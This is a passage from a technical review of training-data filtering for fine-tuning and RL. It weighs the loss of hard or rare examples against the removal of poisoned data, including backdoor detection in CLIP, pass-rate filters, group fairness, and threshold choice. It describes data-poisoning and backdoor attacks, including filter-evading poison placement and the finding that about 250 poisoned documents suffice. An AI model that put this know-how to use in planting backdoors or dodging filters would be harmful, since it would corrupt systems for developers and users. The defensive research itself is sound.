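| OpenR1-Math-94k | MATH500 | 61.1 | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| OpenMath, 200,000 examples | MATH500 | 71.7 | 70.1 | 69.0 |
| OpenScience, 200,000 examples | MMLU | 53.4 | 53.0 | 41.2 |

Training on the hard third alone never gave the best results, and for science it gave by far the worst. But a filter usually removes hard examples from a mixture, which is different from training on them alone. When Liu, Chen and colleagues deleted the longest 10% of solutions from OpenR1-Math, accuracy on MATH500 rose if the training set was small and fell if it was large. Deleting the shortest 10% did little good in small training sets but helped in large ones.

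They then sorted OpenMath solutions into seven length ranges, from under 1,000 tokens to 16,000–20,000, and fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 128,000 examples from one range at a time. For a given number of examples, an intermediate difficulty worked best, and the best difficulty rose as the dataset grew. It was also higher for a stronger base model than for a weaker one. The pattern was similar for a Llama model and for science questions.

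It also held when they measured difficulty by the base model's average loss per token, the score that a loss filter uses. The best training examples had a loss between 0.6 and 0.8 when there was little data, and between 1.2 and 1.4 when there was more. The examples in this experiment had losses from 0.4 to 2.2, so a filter that deleted everything above 1.2 would have removed the examples most useful in the larger datasets.

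Liu, Chen and colleagues explain the pattern with two gaps. The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's performance on its training examples and on new examples of the same kind. It is large when the training examples are hard and there are too few of them to learn from. The extrapolation gap comes from differences between the training data and the test, and it is large when a model trains on easy problems and is tested on hard ones. More data shrinks the generalisation gap, but it does little to shrink the extrapolation gap if the added data is easy.

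Both gaps appeared in experiments with computer-generated arithmetic problems, where difficulty is the number of operations needed. The starting model had been trained on problems with two to eight operations. Further training on relatively easy problems made it better at easy questions but worse at harder ones. Training on too few very hard problems made it worse at every level. With more hard problems, it began to improve on hard questions.

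A mathematical bound gives the two gaps a more exact form. With probability at least 1 − δ,

test loss ≤ training loss + C·√[(KL + ln(1/δ) + 2.5 ln n + 8) / (2n − 1)] + C·TV.

Here n is the number of training examples and C is the largest possible loss. KL measures how far fine-tuning moves the model from the pretrained one, and TV measures how much the test questions differ from the training data. For a fixed KL, the square-root term shrinks as n grows, while the last term stays the same. If a filter deletes the hard examples and the test contains hard questions, TV rises. Liu, Chen and colleagues offer the interpretation that hard examples raise KL, but the bound does not prove it.

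They also tested Dynamic Fine-Tuning, a training method that resembles a mild loss filter. Instead of deleting whole examples, it reduces the influence of tokens to which the model assigns low probability. It did better than ordinary fine-tuning when the data was too hard for the number of examples available. With enough data, ordinary fine-tuning did better, apparently because it could fit complex examples more closely.

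These results seem to conflict with Feldman's argument that single examples can be especially valuable. But Feldman's model assumes that learning one subtype does not damage the others, whereas fine-tuning on a few very hard problems did damage performance on easier ones. It is also unclear whether the value of hard demonstrations of a rare skill depends on the size of the whole dataset or on the number of demonstrations of that skill. A dataset might contain 100,000 demonstrations but only forty on reading tide tables. If the model has to learn the skill largely from those forty, the hardest of them may do little good.

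### Difficulty and length filters on other reasoning data

In *OpenMMReasoner*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to reason about images. They had a stronger model answer each of about 103,000 questions up to eight times and kept the answers that passed a check, which left about 583,000 demonstrations. They then tried two common filters and measured average accuracy on three tests of visual mathematics.

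| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---:|
| One sampled answer per question | 50.5% |
| Eight sampled answers per question, no filter | 55.2% |
| Eight sampled answers, length filter | 54.2% |
| Eight sampled answers, difficulty filter | 51.3% |

The difficulty filter cancelled most of the gain from sampling more answers. The length filter did less harm, but it removed very short answers, so its effect isn't evidence about deleting long proofs. Zhang and colleagues attribute both losses to a reduced variety of answers and used neither kind of filter in their final recipe. They measured difficulty by how often the stronger model had answered correctly, and a filter based on that measure can remove easy questions as well as hard ones. The result therefore shows that filtering by difficulty did harm, but not that losing the hardest examples in particular caused it.

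Selecting training data for difficulty can also hurt a model. In *KNOWLEDGE or REASONING??* (2025), a model fine-tuned on about 40,000 medical demonstrations averaged 52.79% on five tests. Selecting demonstrations by difficulty alone lowered the average to 49.28%, while selecting them by quality matched the full dataset's average. Medical questions often depend on particular facts, and selecting by difficulty can drop easy questions that teach those facts.

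*Beyond Distillation* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on only hard medical questions gave worse results on most benchmarks than training on easy or medium ones, but the best results on MedXpert, a test of expert-level medicine. A filter that removed hard medical questions might therefore improve a model's scores on several common tests while making it worse at the cases where doctors would most want help.

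### Pass-rate filters in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, developers often measure difficulty by the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, published the cutoffs for their dataset, GURU. They had a weak model and a strong model attempt every problem 16 times and removed a problem if any of these conditions held:

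- the weak model solved it at least 15 times;
- the strong model never solved it;
- the weak model solved it more often than the strong model did.

The first rule removes problems that are too easy to teach much. The second targets ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers and tasks that need outside tools. Cheng and colleagues found that the problems covered by the third often had a wrong reference answer, which they suspect the weak model had memorised from earlier training.

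Sixteen attempts cannot separate impossible problems from very hard ones. If the strong model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it fails all 16 with probability (1 − p)¹⁶. For a problem it solves one time in twenty, that probability is 44%, so the rule would delete nearly half of the valid problems at that level of difficulty.

Cheng and colleagues added stricter rules in two subjects. In science, they kept a problem only if the strong model's pass rate exceeded the weak model's by at least 50 percentage points. This removed every problem that the strong model solved less than half the time. They chose the rule because both the science questions and the model that graded the answers were unreliable. The next table shows the combined effect of all these rules, including those that remove easy problems, with percentages calculated from the counts.

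| Subject | Problems before | Problems after | Removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mathematics | 118,200 | 54,400 | 54% |
| Code | 23,700 | 18,100 | 24% |
| Science | 31,700 | 3,600 | 89% |
| Logic | 13,600 | 6,300 | 54% |
| Simulation | 12,100 | 3,700 | 69% |
| Tables | 10,300 | 6,100 | 41% |

Simulation problems ask the model to work out what a program does without running it. Like logic puzzles and questions about tables, they are probably rare in pretraining data. When Cheng and colleagues trained models on 3,000 problems from one subject at a time, performance on mathematics, code and science improved even when the training problems came from other subjects, while performance on logic, simulation and tables improved mainly when the models trained on problems of the same kind. So if a filter deletes most of the data for a rare skill, adding mathematics problems is unlikely to make up for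 the loss.

Filtering the training data for one subject can also affect performance in another. Cheng and colleagues compared training on all their mathematics problems with training on a filtered set of mostly harder ones. The filtered set raised accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, from 15.8% to 21.7%. But accuracy on HumanEval, a test of fairly simple programming, fell from 82.3% to 73.1%, a drop that a developer who tested only mathematics would have missed.

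### Problems that a model never solves

The case for removing problems with a pass rate of zero is strong, because models learn nothing from them under common training methods and many of the problems are faulty. For *Cog-DRIFT*, Chen, Prasad and colleagues (2026) collected 8,922 mathematics problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed in all 64 attempts. GPT-5.4 judged about a third of the questions incomplete or unanswerable. It then attempted each problem three times, and its majority answer matched the reference answer for only 958.

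Some of the other 7,964 problems may be valid ones that GPT-5.4 got wrong. But with the training method described below, a small Llama model scored 32.2% on MATH500 after training on the 958 problems and 24.2% after training on all 8,922. The Qwen model scored about the same with either set. This kind of filter would probably also remove many wrong reference answers planted by an attacker, along with valid problems that the checking model could not solve.

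Chen and colleagues also show that a model can learn from the remaining hard problems if their format is changed. They rewrote each problem as a multiple-choice question with four or ten options, and as a question with part of the answer filled in. With four options, the Qwen model's accuracy rose from zero to 33.8%, compared with 25% for random guessing, which gave it some correct attempts to learn from. Each problem started in the easiest format and moved to a harder one once the model solved it in at least half of its attempts, ending with the original question.

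The next table compares this method, Cog-DRIFT, with ordinary reinforcement learning on the hard problems. The average covers six tests, including the one made up of problems the Qwen model had never solved.

| Training | Qwen, unsolved problems | Qwen, average | Llama, unsolved problems | Llama, average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0% | 35.9% | 0% | 13.2% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 6.4% | 33.9% | 0% | 9.9% |
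| Cog-DRIFT | 10.1% | 40.9% | 8.6% | 17.7% |

Ordinary training on these problems made both models worse on average, so a developer with no better method would have been right to leave them out. Training on the same problems with Cog-DRIFT improved both models. A pass rate of zero therefore depends partly on the question's format, and a developer who permanently deletes such problems may lose data that a later training method could use.

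The method still fails on about nine tenths of the previously unsolved problems, and it works only on problems with a short, known answer that can be offered as a multiple-choice option. It would not directly help with a rare skill such as writing a good legal letter.

### Data curation that keeps only hard examples

Some developers keep the examples that a loss filter would probably delete. Lin and colleagues built 1.8 million demonstrations, then had a 4-billion-parameter model attempt each question four times and kept only the questions it failed every time. This left 123,000 demonstrations, or 7% of the data. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on them averaged 73.3% across the benchmarks, compared with 75.7% for the best model trained on the full dataset.

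The hard 7% evidently contributed far more per example than the rest. If a poison filter had first deleted the hardest tenth of the dataset, it could have removed most of this subset. Training on the remaining easy examples might still have produced a good average score, but the developer could no longer have gotten nearly the same result from a small fraction of the data.

Lin and colleagues' rule is largely compatible with Cheng and colleagues' rule, though the two look like opposites. Both favour problems that are hard for a weak model and solvable for a strong one. Lin and colleagues selected questions that a small model failed but for which a much larger model had already produced an answer matching the reference. Cheng and colleagues deleted questions on which their strong model had a pass rate of zero.

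The conflict with loss-based poison filtering is harder to avoid. *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early* (2026) selects difficult reasoning examples by randomly changing a model's weights and looking for examples whose loss rises sharply. The paper presents this as a way to find both complex examples and ones unlike the rest of the data. A security team could use the same measurement to choose which examples to delete.

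Keeping hard examples without checking their answers can concentrate poison. Suppose 1% of a dataset has planted wrong answers, and a small model never gives those answers. A rule that keeps only the questions the model fails would keep all the poison. If it kept 7% of the clean examples, poison would make up about 13% of what remained. Lin and colleagues reduced this risk by checking answers before they selected for difficulty, which removed about a fifth of their demonstrations. The check would probably catch most planted wrong answers, but it would be less useful for tasks without a reference answer.

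## Average accuracy and accuracy for small groups after filtering

Developers usually judge a filter by training a model on the remaining data and measuring its average accuracy, which may change little even when a small group loses a lot of accuracy. Heavy filtering can seem to do little harm by this measure, as it did in the tests of CUBE.

### Why an average can hide a loss

If group g makes up a share w_g of the test set and the model's accuracy on it is a_g, then

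average accuracy = Σ w_g · a_g.

Suppose a group makes up 2% of the test and filtering lowers the model's accuracy on it from 70% to 60%, while accuracy on the rest stays at 80%. The average falls from 79.8% to 79.6%. If the filter also deletes some mislabelled examples and accuracy on the other 98% rises by 0.2 points, the average stays at about 79.8%.

A drop of 0.2 points is also too small to detect reliably. On a test of 10,000 questions, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10,000), or 0.4 points. Reporting the group's accuracy separately helps, but the group has only 200 questions. If two models' errors are independent, the difference between their scores on the group has a standard error of nearly 5 points. On a test of 1,000 questions, the group would have only 20 questions, and the ten-point loss would amount to two more wrong answers.

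Researchers who study this problem often report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among a set of groups chosen in advance. This measure can reveal harm only to groups labelled in the test set.

### Filtering a poisoned image-text dataset

In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) poisoned 2.3 million image-caption pairs from the web collection CC3M, filtered them and retrained on what remained. They used CLIP, which trains one network on images and another on captions so that a picture and its caption get similar representations. In the simplest attack, they stamped a small black-and-white patch on 0.01% of the images and gave those images captions about bananas.

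Their filter, DAO, compares how sparse the data is around an image with how sparse it is around the image's neighbours. Let d(q) be the distance from image q to its k-th nearest neighbour. The score is

s(q) = (1/k) · Σₒ [d(q) / d(o)]^m(o),

where the sum runs over the k nearest neighbours o, and m(o) estimates how many dimensions the data around o spreads into. A score above 1 suggests an outlier. Huang and colleagues deleted the 10% of pairs with the highest scores and trained a new model on the rest. Poison never exceeded 0.1% of the data, so at least 99% of the deleted pairs were clean.

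The table gives results for four of the nine attacks. Accuracy is measured on ImageNet, where the model chooses the class whose description best matches the picture.

| Attack | Success before | Success after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Patch, captions changed | 100% | 0% | 17.0% | 16.2% |
| Patch, captions unchanged | 95.0% | 0% | 17.1% | 16.7% |
| "Nashville" photo filter | 78.7% | 9.6% | 16.7% | 16.1% |
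| Three triggers with different targets | 74.7% | 15.0% | 16.2% | 16.4% |

In the other five attacks, the success rate fell below 1%. Huang and colleagues reported average accuracy over seven image datasets for eight attacks, and it changed by at most about one percentage point in each.

The researchers attribute the small change to the amount of junk in CC3M, such as placeholder images reading "this image is no longer available". They also found 798 near-identical pictures of birthday candles with the same caption, which seem to have created a backdoor by accident. A pattern reconstructed from these pictures made the model match 92% of test images to that caption. Deleting such data probably helps, even though it counts as clean.

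Huang and colleagues' evaluation could not show whether the filter harmed rare kinds of picture, because they reported one accuracy per dataset, without a breakdown by class, region or group of people. The models also scored too low on some tests to lose much accuracy. They identified car models correctly only 1.0% to 1.5% of the time, so losing that ability completely would lower the seven-dataset average by about 0.2 percentage points.

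There is some reason to expect filtering to harm rare kinds of pictures. Huang and colleagues computed the scores in random batches of 2,048 and argue that poisoned images stand out because most or all of their nearest neighbours in the batch are clean. A valid picture of a kind that makes up 0.01% of the data would also usually be the only one of its kind in its batch, so its nearest neighbours would show something else.

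Accuracy on individual datasets sometimes changed more than the published averages. In a second test, Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each model's image representations. For one attack with three triggers, average accuracy across seven datasets fell from 57.3% to 54.2% after filtering, but accuracy on photographs of food fell from 54.4% to 47.1%, and accuracy on another dataset rose slightly. Food accuracy fell by less than three points in the other attacks, so random variation between training runs may explain part of the larger drop. The filtered data was for pretraining, and filtering post-training data could have quite different effects.

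### The claim that outlier removal increases discrimination

*SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*, a survey by Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, lists greater discriminatory behaviour as a side effect of outlier removal. The survey defines discriminatory behaviour as a model behaving differently for different groups, for instance by being less accurate for one of them. It cites only the study by Shekhar and colleagues for the claim, and that study measured something else.

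Shekhar and colleagues measured how often a detector flags members of each group, but they did not delete the flagged records and train a model on the rest. The detector flagged tweets in AAL nearly three times as often as other tweets, although abuse was equally common in both groups. The gaps were smaller in census data, where it flagged 4.3% of women and 3.6% of men, and in credit-card data, where it flagged 6.4% of customers aged 25 or under and 4.5% of older ones. The survey also reports that the bias grows with the size of the dataset, but Shekhar and colleagues varied the ratio of the groups' sizes.

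The detector was also poor at finding abuse. It scored an abusive AAL tweet higher than a non-abusive one only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Most of the AAL tweets it flagged were therefore harmless.

Deleting the flagged tweets might still not have made a model much worse at AAL. The dataset had 3,982 tweets, 796 of them in AAL. The flag rates imply that a filter would delete about 81 of the AAL tweets and 118 of the others, which lowers the AAL share from 20% to 18.9%. A model trained on the remaining tweets would have seen nearly as much AAL.

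The survey's claim has two parts. The first, that outlier detectors flag some minorities too often, has good support. In *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection*, Livanos and Davidson (2024) studied photographs of faces and found several causes, including irrelevant features that are common in one group, such as men's hats, and the rarity of a group. The second part, that deleting the flagged examples makes the trained model worse for those minorities, needs separate evidence.

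### Data pruning and the worst class

Some of that evidence comes from data pruning, which deletes training examples to save computation. *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) tested several pruning methods on image classifiers and measured accuracy for each class. One method, Dynamic Uncertainty, keeps the images on which the model's predictions vary most during training. Classifiers trained on those images had arguably the best average accuracy in some tests, but very poor accuracy on the worst class. The method deleted the most images from classes that were already hard to classify, and when it reduced CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, to a tenth of its size, it removed some classes entirely.

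Vysogorets and colleagues use a simple model to explain how deletions shift errors between classes. Each example is a single number. The easy class follows a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 0.5, and the hard class has mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The classifier assigns everything above a cutoff t to the hard class, so the error rates are

easy class: Φ((−1 − t) / 0.5), hard class: Φ(t − 1).

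Training chooses the cutoff t that minimises the average error on the training data. If a filter deletes half of one class at random, that class has less weight in that average and t moves towards it. The first two rows below are from Vysogorets and colleagues, and the third follows from their formula. The test set contains equal numbers of both classes.

| Training data | Cutoff | Error, easy class | Error, hard class | Average error |
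|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Equal numbers | −0.17 | 4.8% | 12.1% | 8.5% |
| Half the easy class deleted | −0.33 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Half the hard class deleted | −0.02 | 2.5% | 15.3% | 8.9% |

Deleting half of the hard class raises its error by more than three points but raises the average error by less than half a point. The average is misleading here, even though the hard class makes up half of the test, because a drop in the easy class's error offsets most of the increase.

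The second row suggests that deletion can also help the worst-performing class. Vysogorets and colleagues used this idea in a pruning method, DRoP, which keeps a larger share of the examples in classes with higher error and deletes at random within each class. When they deleted half of CIFAR-100 this way, accuracy on the worst class rose from 35.8% to 45.4%, while average accuracy fell by less than six points. Giving hard classes more weight in training, without deleting anything, raised worst-class accuracy by only 5.7 points.

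Choosing individual images by a score worked less well than deleting at random within classes, even when the score removed more images from easy classes. Poison filters also choose individual examples by a score, and loss-based ones tend to delete hard examples, the opposite of what DRoP does. The size of these effects probably won't carry over to demonstrations, because pruning deletes far more data than most poison filters and the images have fixed classes. But the experiments show that the choice of which examples to delete can move average and worst-class accuracy in opposite directions. *RCAP* (2026) finds that newer pruning methods still often achieve high average accuracy while doing badly on harder or minority groups.

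### Detoxified language models and AAL

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021), an early study of this kind on language models, applied four methods of reducing toxic output to GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Only one method filters training data, by fine-tuning the model on comments that people had labelled non-toxic. The others steer the model or select among its outputs as it generates text.

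Xu and colleagues measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, on non-toxic tweets. Higher perplexity means the model predicts the text less well. Perplexity rose more on AAL and on tweets mentioning minority identities than on White-aligned English. One of the steering methods multiplied it by 2.1 on White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". With another method at its strongest setting, perplexity on AAL was almost 400 times that on White-aligned English, compared with about three times for the original model.

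Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to the labels. Annotators unfamiliar with AAL often mistake it for toxic language, and many toxic comments are aimed at minorities. As a result, the comments labeled "non-toxic" contain too little AAL and too few mentions of minorities, and a model fine-tuned on them learns to avoid both.

The most dramatic figures come from steering methods, so they are not evidence about deleting data. The fine-tuned model did show a disproportionate rise in perplexity, and people found that its continuations of AAL prompts strayed from the topic more often than the original model's. But Xu and colleagues compared it with the original GPT-2, not with a model fine-tuned on the unfiltered comments, so some of the damage may come from training on online comments and testing on tweets.

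Later studies found similar gaps at other stages of training. Deas and colleagues found them in pretraining filters, and Mire and colleagues found them in reward models. Neither study filtered post-training data and then measured how well the resulting model worked for speakers of African American Language (AAL).

### An experiment in which removing outliers helped

In *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities*, Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022) found that discarding outliers can raise worst-group accuracy. They used two datasets of sentence pairs. In FEVER, a classifier decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. In MultiNLI, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

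Claims with words like "not" or "never" are usually false in FEVER, so a model learns to associate these words with the answer "refuted" and often misclassifies true claims such as "Luis Fonsi does not go by his given name on stage." Only 1,267 of the 178,059 training examples are supported claims with a negation, and an ordinary model was right on 48.6% of such claims in the test set, compared with 87.8% overall.

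An existing method, Just Train Twice, trains a model once, collects the training examples it gets wrong, and trains a second model that gives those examples extra weight. This helps small groups, but it also amplifies wrong labels. Chen and colleagues therefore discarded outliers from the collected errors before the second round. Their outlier score was the Mahalanobis distance,

M(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)],

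where x is the model's internal representation of an example, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance for its labelled class. They discarded 2,077 outliers from the errors in FEVER and 1,821 in MultiNLI. The results are averages over five runs.

| Training method | FEVER, average | FEVER, worst group | MultiNLI, average | MultiNLI, worst group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 87.8% | 48.6% | 84.9% | 72.0% |
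| Just Train Twice | 86.8% | 50.5% | 83.0% | 75.5% |
| Just Train Twice, outliers discarded | 87.4% | 50.2% | 83.0% | 77.3% |

Discarding outliers significantly improved worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI and average accuracy on FEVER, but not worst-group accuracy on FEVER. The worst group in FEVER makes up 0.5% of the test set, or about 60 claims, and its accuracy varied by about three points between runs, so a modest gain or loss would have been hard to detect.

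Chen and colleagues checked 100 outliers from each dataset and found 24 annotation errors in FEVER and 10 in MultiNLI, compared with 1 and 4 among 100 ordinary examples. They suggest that removing such errors partly explains the improvements. It can't be the whole explanation, because worst-group accuracy improved only in MultiNLI, where fewer of the outliers were errors.

The outliers also came from different groups in the two datasets. In MultiNLI, less than 1% of the worst group's errors counted as outliers, so that group improved while losing almost none of its examples. In FEVER, the worst group belongs to the "supported" class, which lost the largest share of its errors and did not improve. Two datasets are too few to establish a pattern, but this is what one would expect if most of the discarded examples were valid.

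This experiment is also weak evidence for deleting outliers. According to the formula for the second round of training, the discarded examples lose their extra weight but stay in the training set, whereas a poison filter would remove them.

### When removal hurts or helps a small group

Deleting examples is most likely to hurt a small group when the examples are correct and come mainly from that group, especially if the model can't learn the same things from other data. It can help the group when the examples are wrong, or when they come from a larger group that dominates training. Removing poison can also help a group that an attacker has targeted. In the experiment by Abbas and colleagues, that group was AAL speakers, and a filter that caught most of the poison might benefit them even if it also deleted some clean AAL prompts.

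Very little of this evidence comes from post-trained language models. The pruning experiments used image classifiers, and the text experiments used BERT and GPT-2, which are tiny by current standards. A modern model learns much more about dialects and rare subjects in pretraining, which may protect small groups from the loss of a few demonstrations. But post-training determines how a model responds to people, and losing even a few demonstrations could matter to a group with only fifty. The tests of CUBE and GradSentry on Llama-2 did include retraining after filtering, but they reported only overall accuracy for each dataset.

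A direct test would fine-tune one model on the full dataset, one on the filtered dataset and one on the full dataset with the same number of examples removed at random. Comparing the last two on each dialect, language and skill would show how much harm comes from the filter's choice of examples rather than from having less data. The test would need several hundred questions per group, because with fewer, a loss of five or ten points could easily be noise.

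## How defenders choose the threshold

Depending on the threshold, the same outlier scores can lead a developer to remove almost no clean data or nearly all of it. Zhao and colleagues' filter deleted an entire dataset because of its automatic threshold, even though its middle-layer scores separated poisoned examples from clean ones well. With the best possible threshold, those scores would have given a recall of 94.8% and an F1 of 95.37%, which implies a false positive rate of only about 0.4%. Finding that threshold requires knowing which examples are poisoned, so developers have to rely on rules that work without this knowledge.

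### Base rates

Suppose a dataset holds a million demonstrations, 250 of them poisoned, and a filter has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. The filter catches about 238 poisoned demonstrations and deletes about 10,000 clean ones, a ratio of about 42 clean to one poisoned. With a false positive rate of 5%, the ratio is about 210 to one. A ratio of one to one would require a false positive rate of about 0.024%, or one clean demonstration in 4,200.

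The ratio depends heavily on the size of the dataset. In the next table, only that size changes. The number of poisoned examples stays at 250, recall at 95% and the false positive rate at 1%.

| Examples in dataset | Clean examples deleted | Clean deleted per poisoned one caught | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 98 | 0.4 | 71% |
| 100,000 | 998 | 4.2 | 19% |
| 1,000,000 | 9,998 | 42 | 2.3% |
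| 10,000,000 | 99,998 | 421 | 0.24% |

Keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed is realistic for some attacks. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and gave the larger models proportionally more text. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. An attacker therefore doesn't need to plant more examples when a developer collects more data, and a given filter's precision falls as the dataset grows. But the attack that Draganov and colleagues developed depends on the percentage of poisoned data. It works about as well with 2,000 poisoned examples in 5,000 as with 4,000 in 10,000.

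A filter with low precision may still do little harm. The filter in the table deletes 1% of the clean data at every dataset size, and a model trained on 9.9 million demonstrations should be about as good as one trained on 10 million. The loss matters more if it falls mainly on a group whose numbers did not grow with the dataset. For example, if the extra nine million demonstrations are all in English, the model still has only 500 in Yoruba to learn from.

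### A threshold based on the costs of errors

A developer who can put a cost on each kind of error can derive the threshold. Let C_keep be the cost of keeping a poisoned example and C_delete the cost of deleting a clean one. Among examples with score s, the expected number of poisoned ones is proportional to N_poison · p(s | poison), where N_poison is the number of poisoned examples in the dataset and p(s | poison) is how common the score s is among them. The expected number of clean ones is proportional to N_clean · p(s | clean). Deleting everything with that score is cheaper than keeping it if

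N_poison · p(s | poison) · C_keep > N_clean · p(s | clean) · C_delete.

Rearranging gives the rule to remove x when

p(s | poison) / p(s | clean) > (N_clean / N_poison) · (C_delete / C_keep).

The left side measures how strongly the score indicates poison. The right side is the odds that a random example is clean, multiplied by the ratio of the harm from deleting a clean example to the harm from keeping a poisoned one. With 250 poisoned examples in a million, the odds are 3,999 to one. If keeping a poisoned example does 100 times as much harm as deleting a clean one, the developer should remove x only if its score is at least 40 times as common among poisoned examples as among clean ones.

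The next table applies the rule to the earlier bell curves, where clean scores follow N(0,1) and poisoned scores follow N(3,1). It also includes 500 valid but unusual examples whose scores follow N(1.5,1). These examples are too few to affect the threshold noticeably.

| C_keep / C_delete | Threshold | Poisoned caught, of 250 | Clean deleted | Deleted from the group of 500 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
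| 1 | 4.26 | 26 | 10 | 1 |
| 100 | 2.73 | 152 | 3,200 | 55 |
| 1,000 | 1.96 | 213 | 24,900 | 161 |
| 10,000 | 1.19 | 241 | 116,100 | 310 |

If missing a poisoned example is as bad as deleting a clean one, the filter should delete almost nothing. A developer who considers a missed poisoned example 10,000 times as bad should use a threshold that deletes 12% of the clean data and 62% of the unusual group. Both choices follow correctly from the rule, so the quality of the result depends on how well the developer estimates how bad each error is.

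The rule also treats each missed example as equally harmful, which isn't realistic for backdoors. In the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents reliably planted the backdoor but 100 did not. Catching 152 of 250 would leave 98, which might be too few for the attack to work. If the attacker had planted 500, catching 152 would leave 348, and the attack would probably still work.

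The harm from deleting a clean example also varies. As the dataset grows, the odds on the right side of the rule rise, which would make the filter more lenient even though the 250 poisoned examples are just as dangerous. But each ordinary clean example also becomes less valuable as the developer collects more like it. If its value falls in inverse proportion to the size of the dataset, the two effects cancel and the threshold doesn't change. A Yoruba example keeps its value if the number of Yoruba examples stays the same, so using a single value for all clean data understates the harm of deleting it. Assigning such examples a higher value would amount to using group-specific thresholds.

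In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) tested a cost-based threshold on a related problem, filtering poisoned documents that a language model retrieves to answer a question, instead of poisoned training examples. They used an equivalent form of the rule, which blocks a document if its probability of being poisoned is at least 1/(1 + ρ), where ρ is C_keep / C_delete. With ρ = 100, the filter blocks any document with at least about a 1% chance of being poisoned.

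In 12 of 26 combinations of document collection and attack, the cost-based threshold led to the same decisions as a cutoff of 0.5. In five of the 12, the two costs were equal, so the thresholds were identical. In others, nearly all the scores were close to 0 or 1, so moving the threshold between those extremes changed no decisions. The costs mattered when more scores fell in between. On legal documents with poison padded to a normal length, the cost-based threshold reduced the estimated harm per 1,000 questions from 4,195 to 2,585 units.

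The rule also needs accurate probabilities, which can be difficult to get. Kumar and Sahaym calibrated their detector on sets of documents in which 34% were poisoned, then used it where the share ranged from 9% to 75%. A developer filtering post-training data is usually in an even worse position, knowing neither N_poison nor p(s | poison). Most filters in use set the threshold without this calculation.

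### Fixed quotas

The simplest rule removes a fixed share of the data. Koh and colleagues had each of their five detectors remove the 5% of examples with the highest scores in each class, while the attacker added poison equal to 3% of the clean data. For every 10,000 clean examples there were 300 poisoned ones, and the filter removed 515 of these 10,300. Even if it caught all the poison, it would delete 215 clean examples, and if it caught none, it would delete 515.

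Koh and colleagues designed attacks to evade the filters. For detectors based on the distance to a class average, they searched for harmful examples whose scores stayed below the threshold. For the nearest-neighbour detector, they placed the poisoned examples close together. The attacks raised a spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%, even though the defender removed 5% of the data. Koh and colleagues also point out that an attacker could place poison so that the defender throws out particularly useful clean examples, although they did not test this. Under a fixed quota, such an attack could do harm even if training on the poison itself had no effect on the model.

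Setting the quota within each class prevents the filter from removing a larger share of a small class than of a large one. But the tests used simple classifiers, mostly with two classes. Demonstrations do not come in classes, and even if they were grouped by subject, a 5% quota within "mathematics" could still remove most of the proofs in an unusual notation.

Spectral signatures removes 1.5 times the maximum number of poisoned examples the defender expects, so its quota depends on a guess. The table shows the effect of different guesses for a dataset of 100,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. It assumes that the scores rank every poisoned example above every clean one.

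| Expected maximum | Deleted | Poisoned caught | Clean deleted |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 (0.05%) | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| 100 (0.1%) | 150 | 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 (1%) | 1,500 | 100 | 1,400 |
| 5,000 (5%) | 7,500 | 100 | 7,400 |

A cautious developer who allows for 5% poison deletes 74 clean examples for each poisoned one, even with a perfect detector. The filter deletes the clean examples with the highest scores, which could easily include every one of 500 Yoruba demonstrations. Guessing too low avoids this but leaves poison in the data. Developers don't know how much poison attackers planted, so those worried about attacks have a reason to guess high.

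### Calibration on clean data

A developer can instead set the threshold to give a chosen false positive rate on reference data believed to be clean, as Draganov and colleagues did with their word-frequency filter. This limits the loss in advance and does not require a guess about the attacker. But the false positive rate may be different on the data that needs filtering. The word-frequency filter, set to flag 5% of the reference data, flagged almost none of the clean examples in a dataset with a planted trigger word.

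Kumar and Sahaym compared the intended and actual rates for three calibrated filters, averaged over four document collections.

| Filter | Intended false positive rate | Actual rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Perplexity | 1% | 0.3% |
| RAGuard | 10% | 9.8% |
| DRS | 1% | 10.3% |

DRS flags documents that stand out in directions along which clean documents hardly vary. It blocked between 3.5% and 15.4% of the clean documents in each collection. Kumar and Sahaym calibrated it on documents retrieved for 20 questions and tested it on documents for 40 others, so the difference in subject may explain part of the gap between the actual and target rates. An earlier version, calibrated on only 199 clean documents, blocked between 51.7% and 98.5% of clean documents while aiming for 1%. Each document was represented by 384 numbers, and with fewer documents than numbers, some directions show no variation in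 the sample, so almost any new document looks extreme along them.

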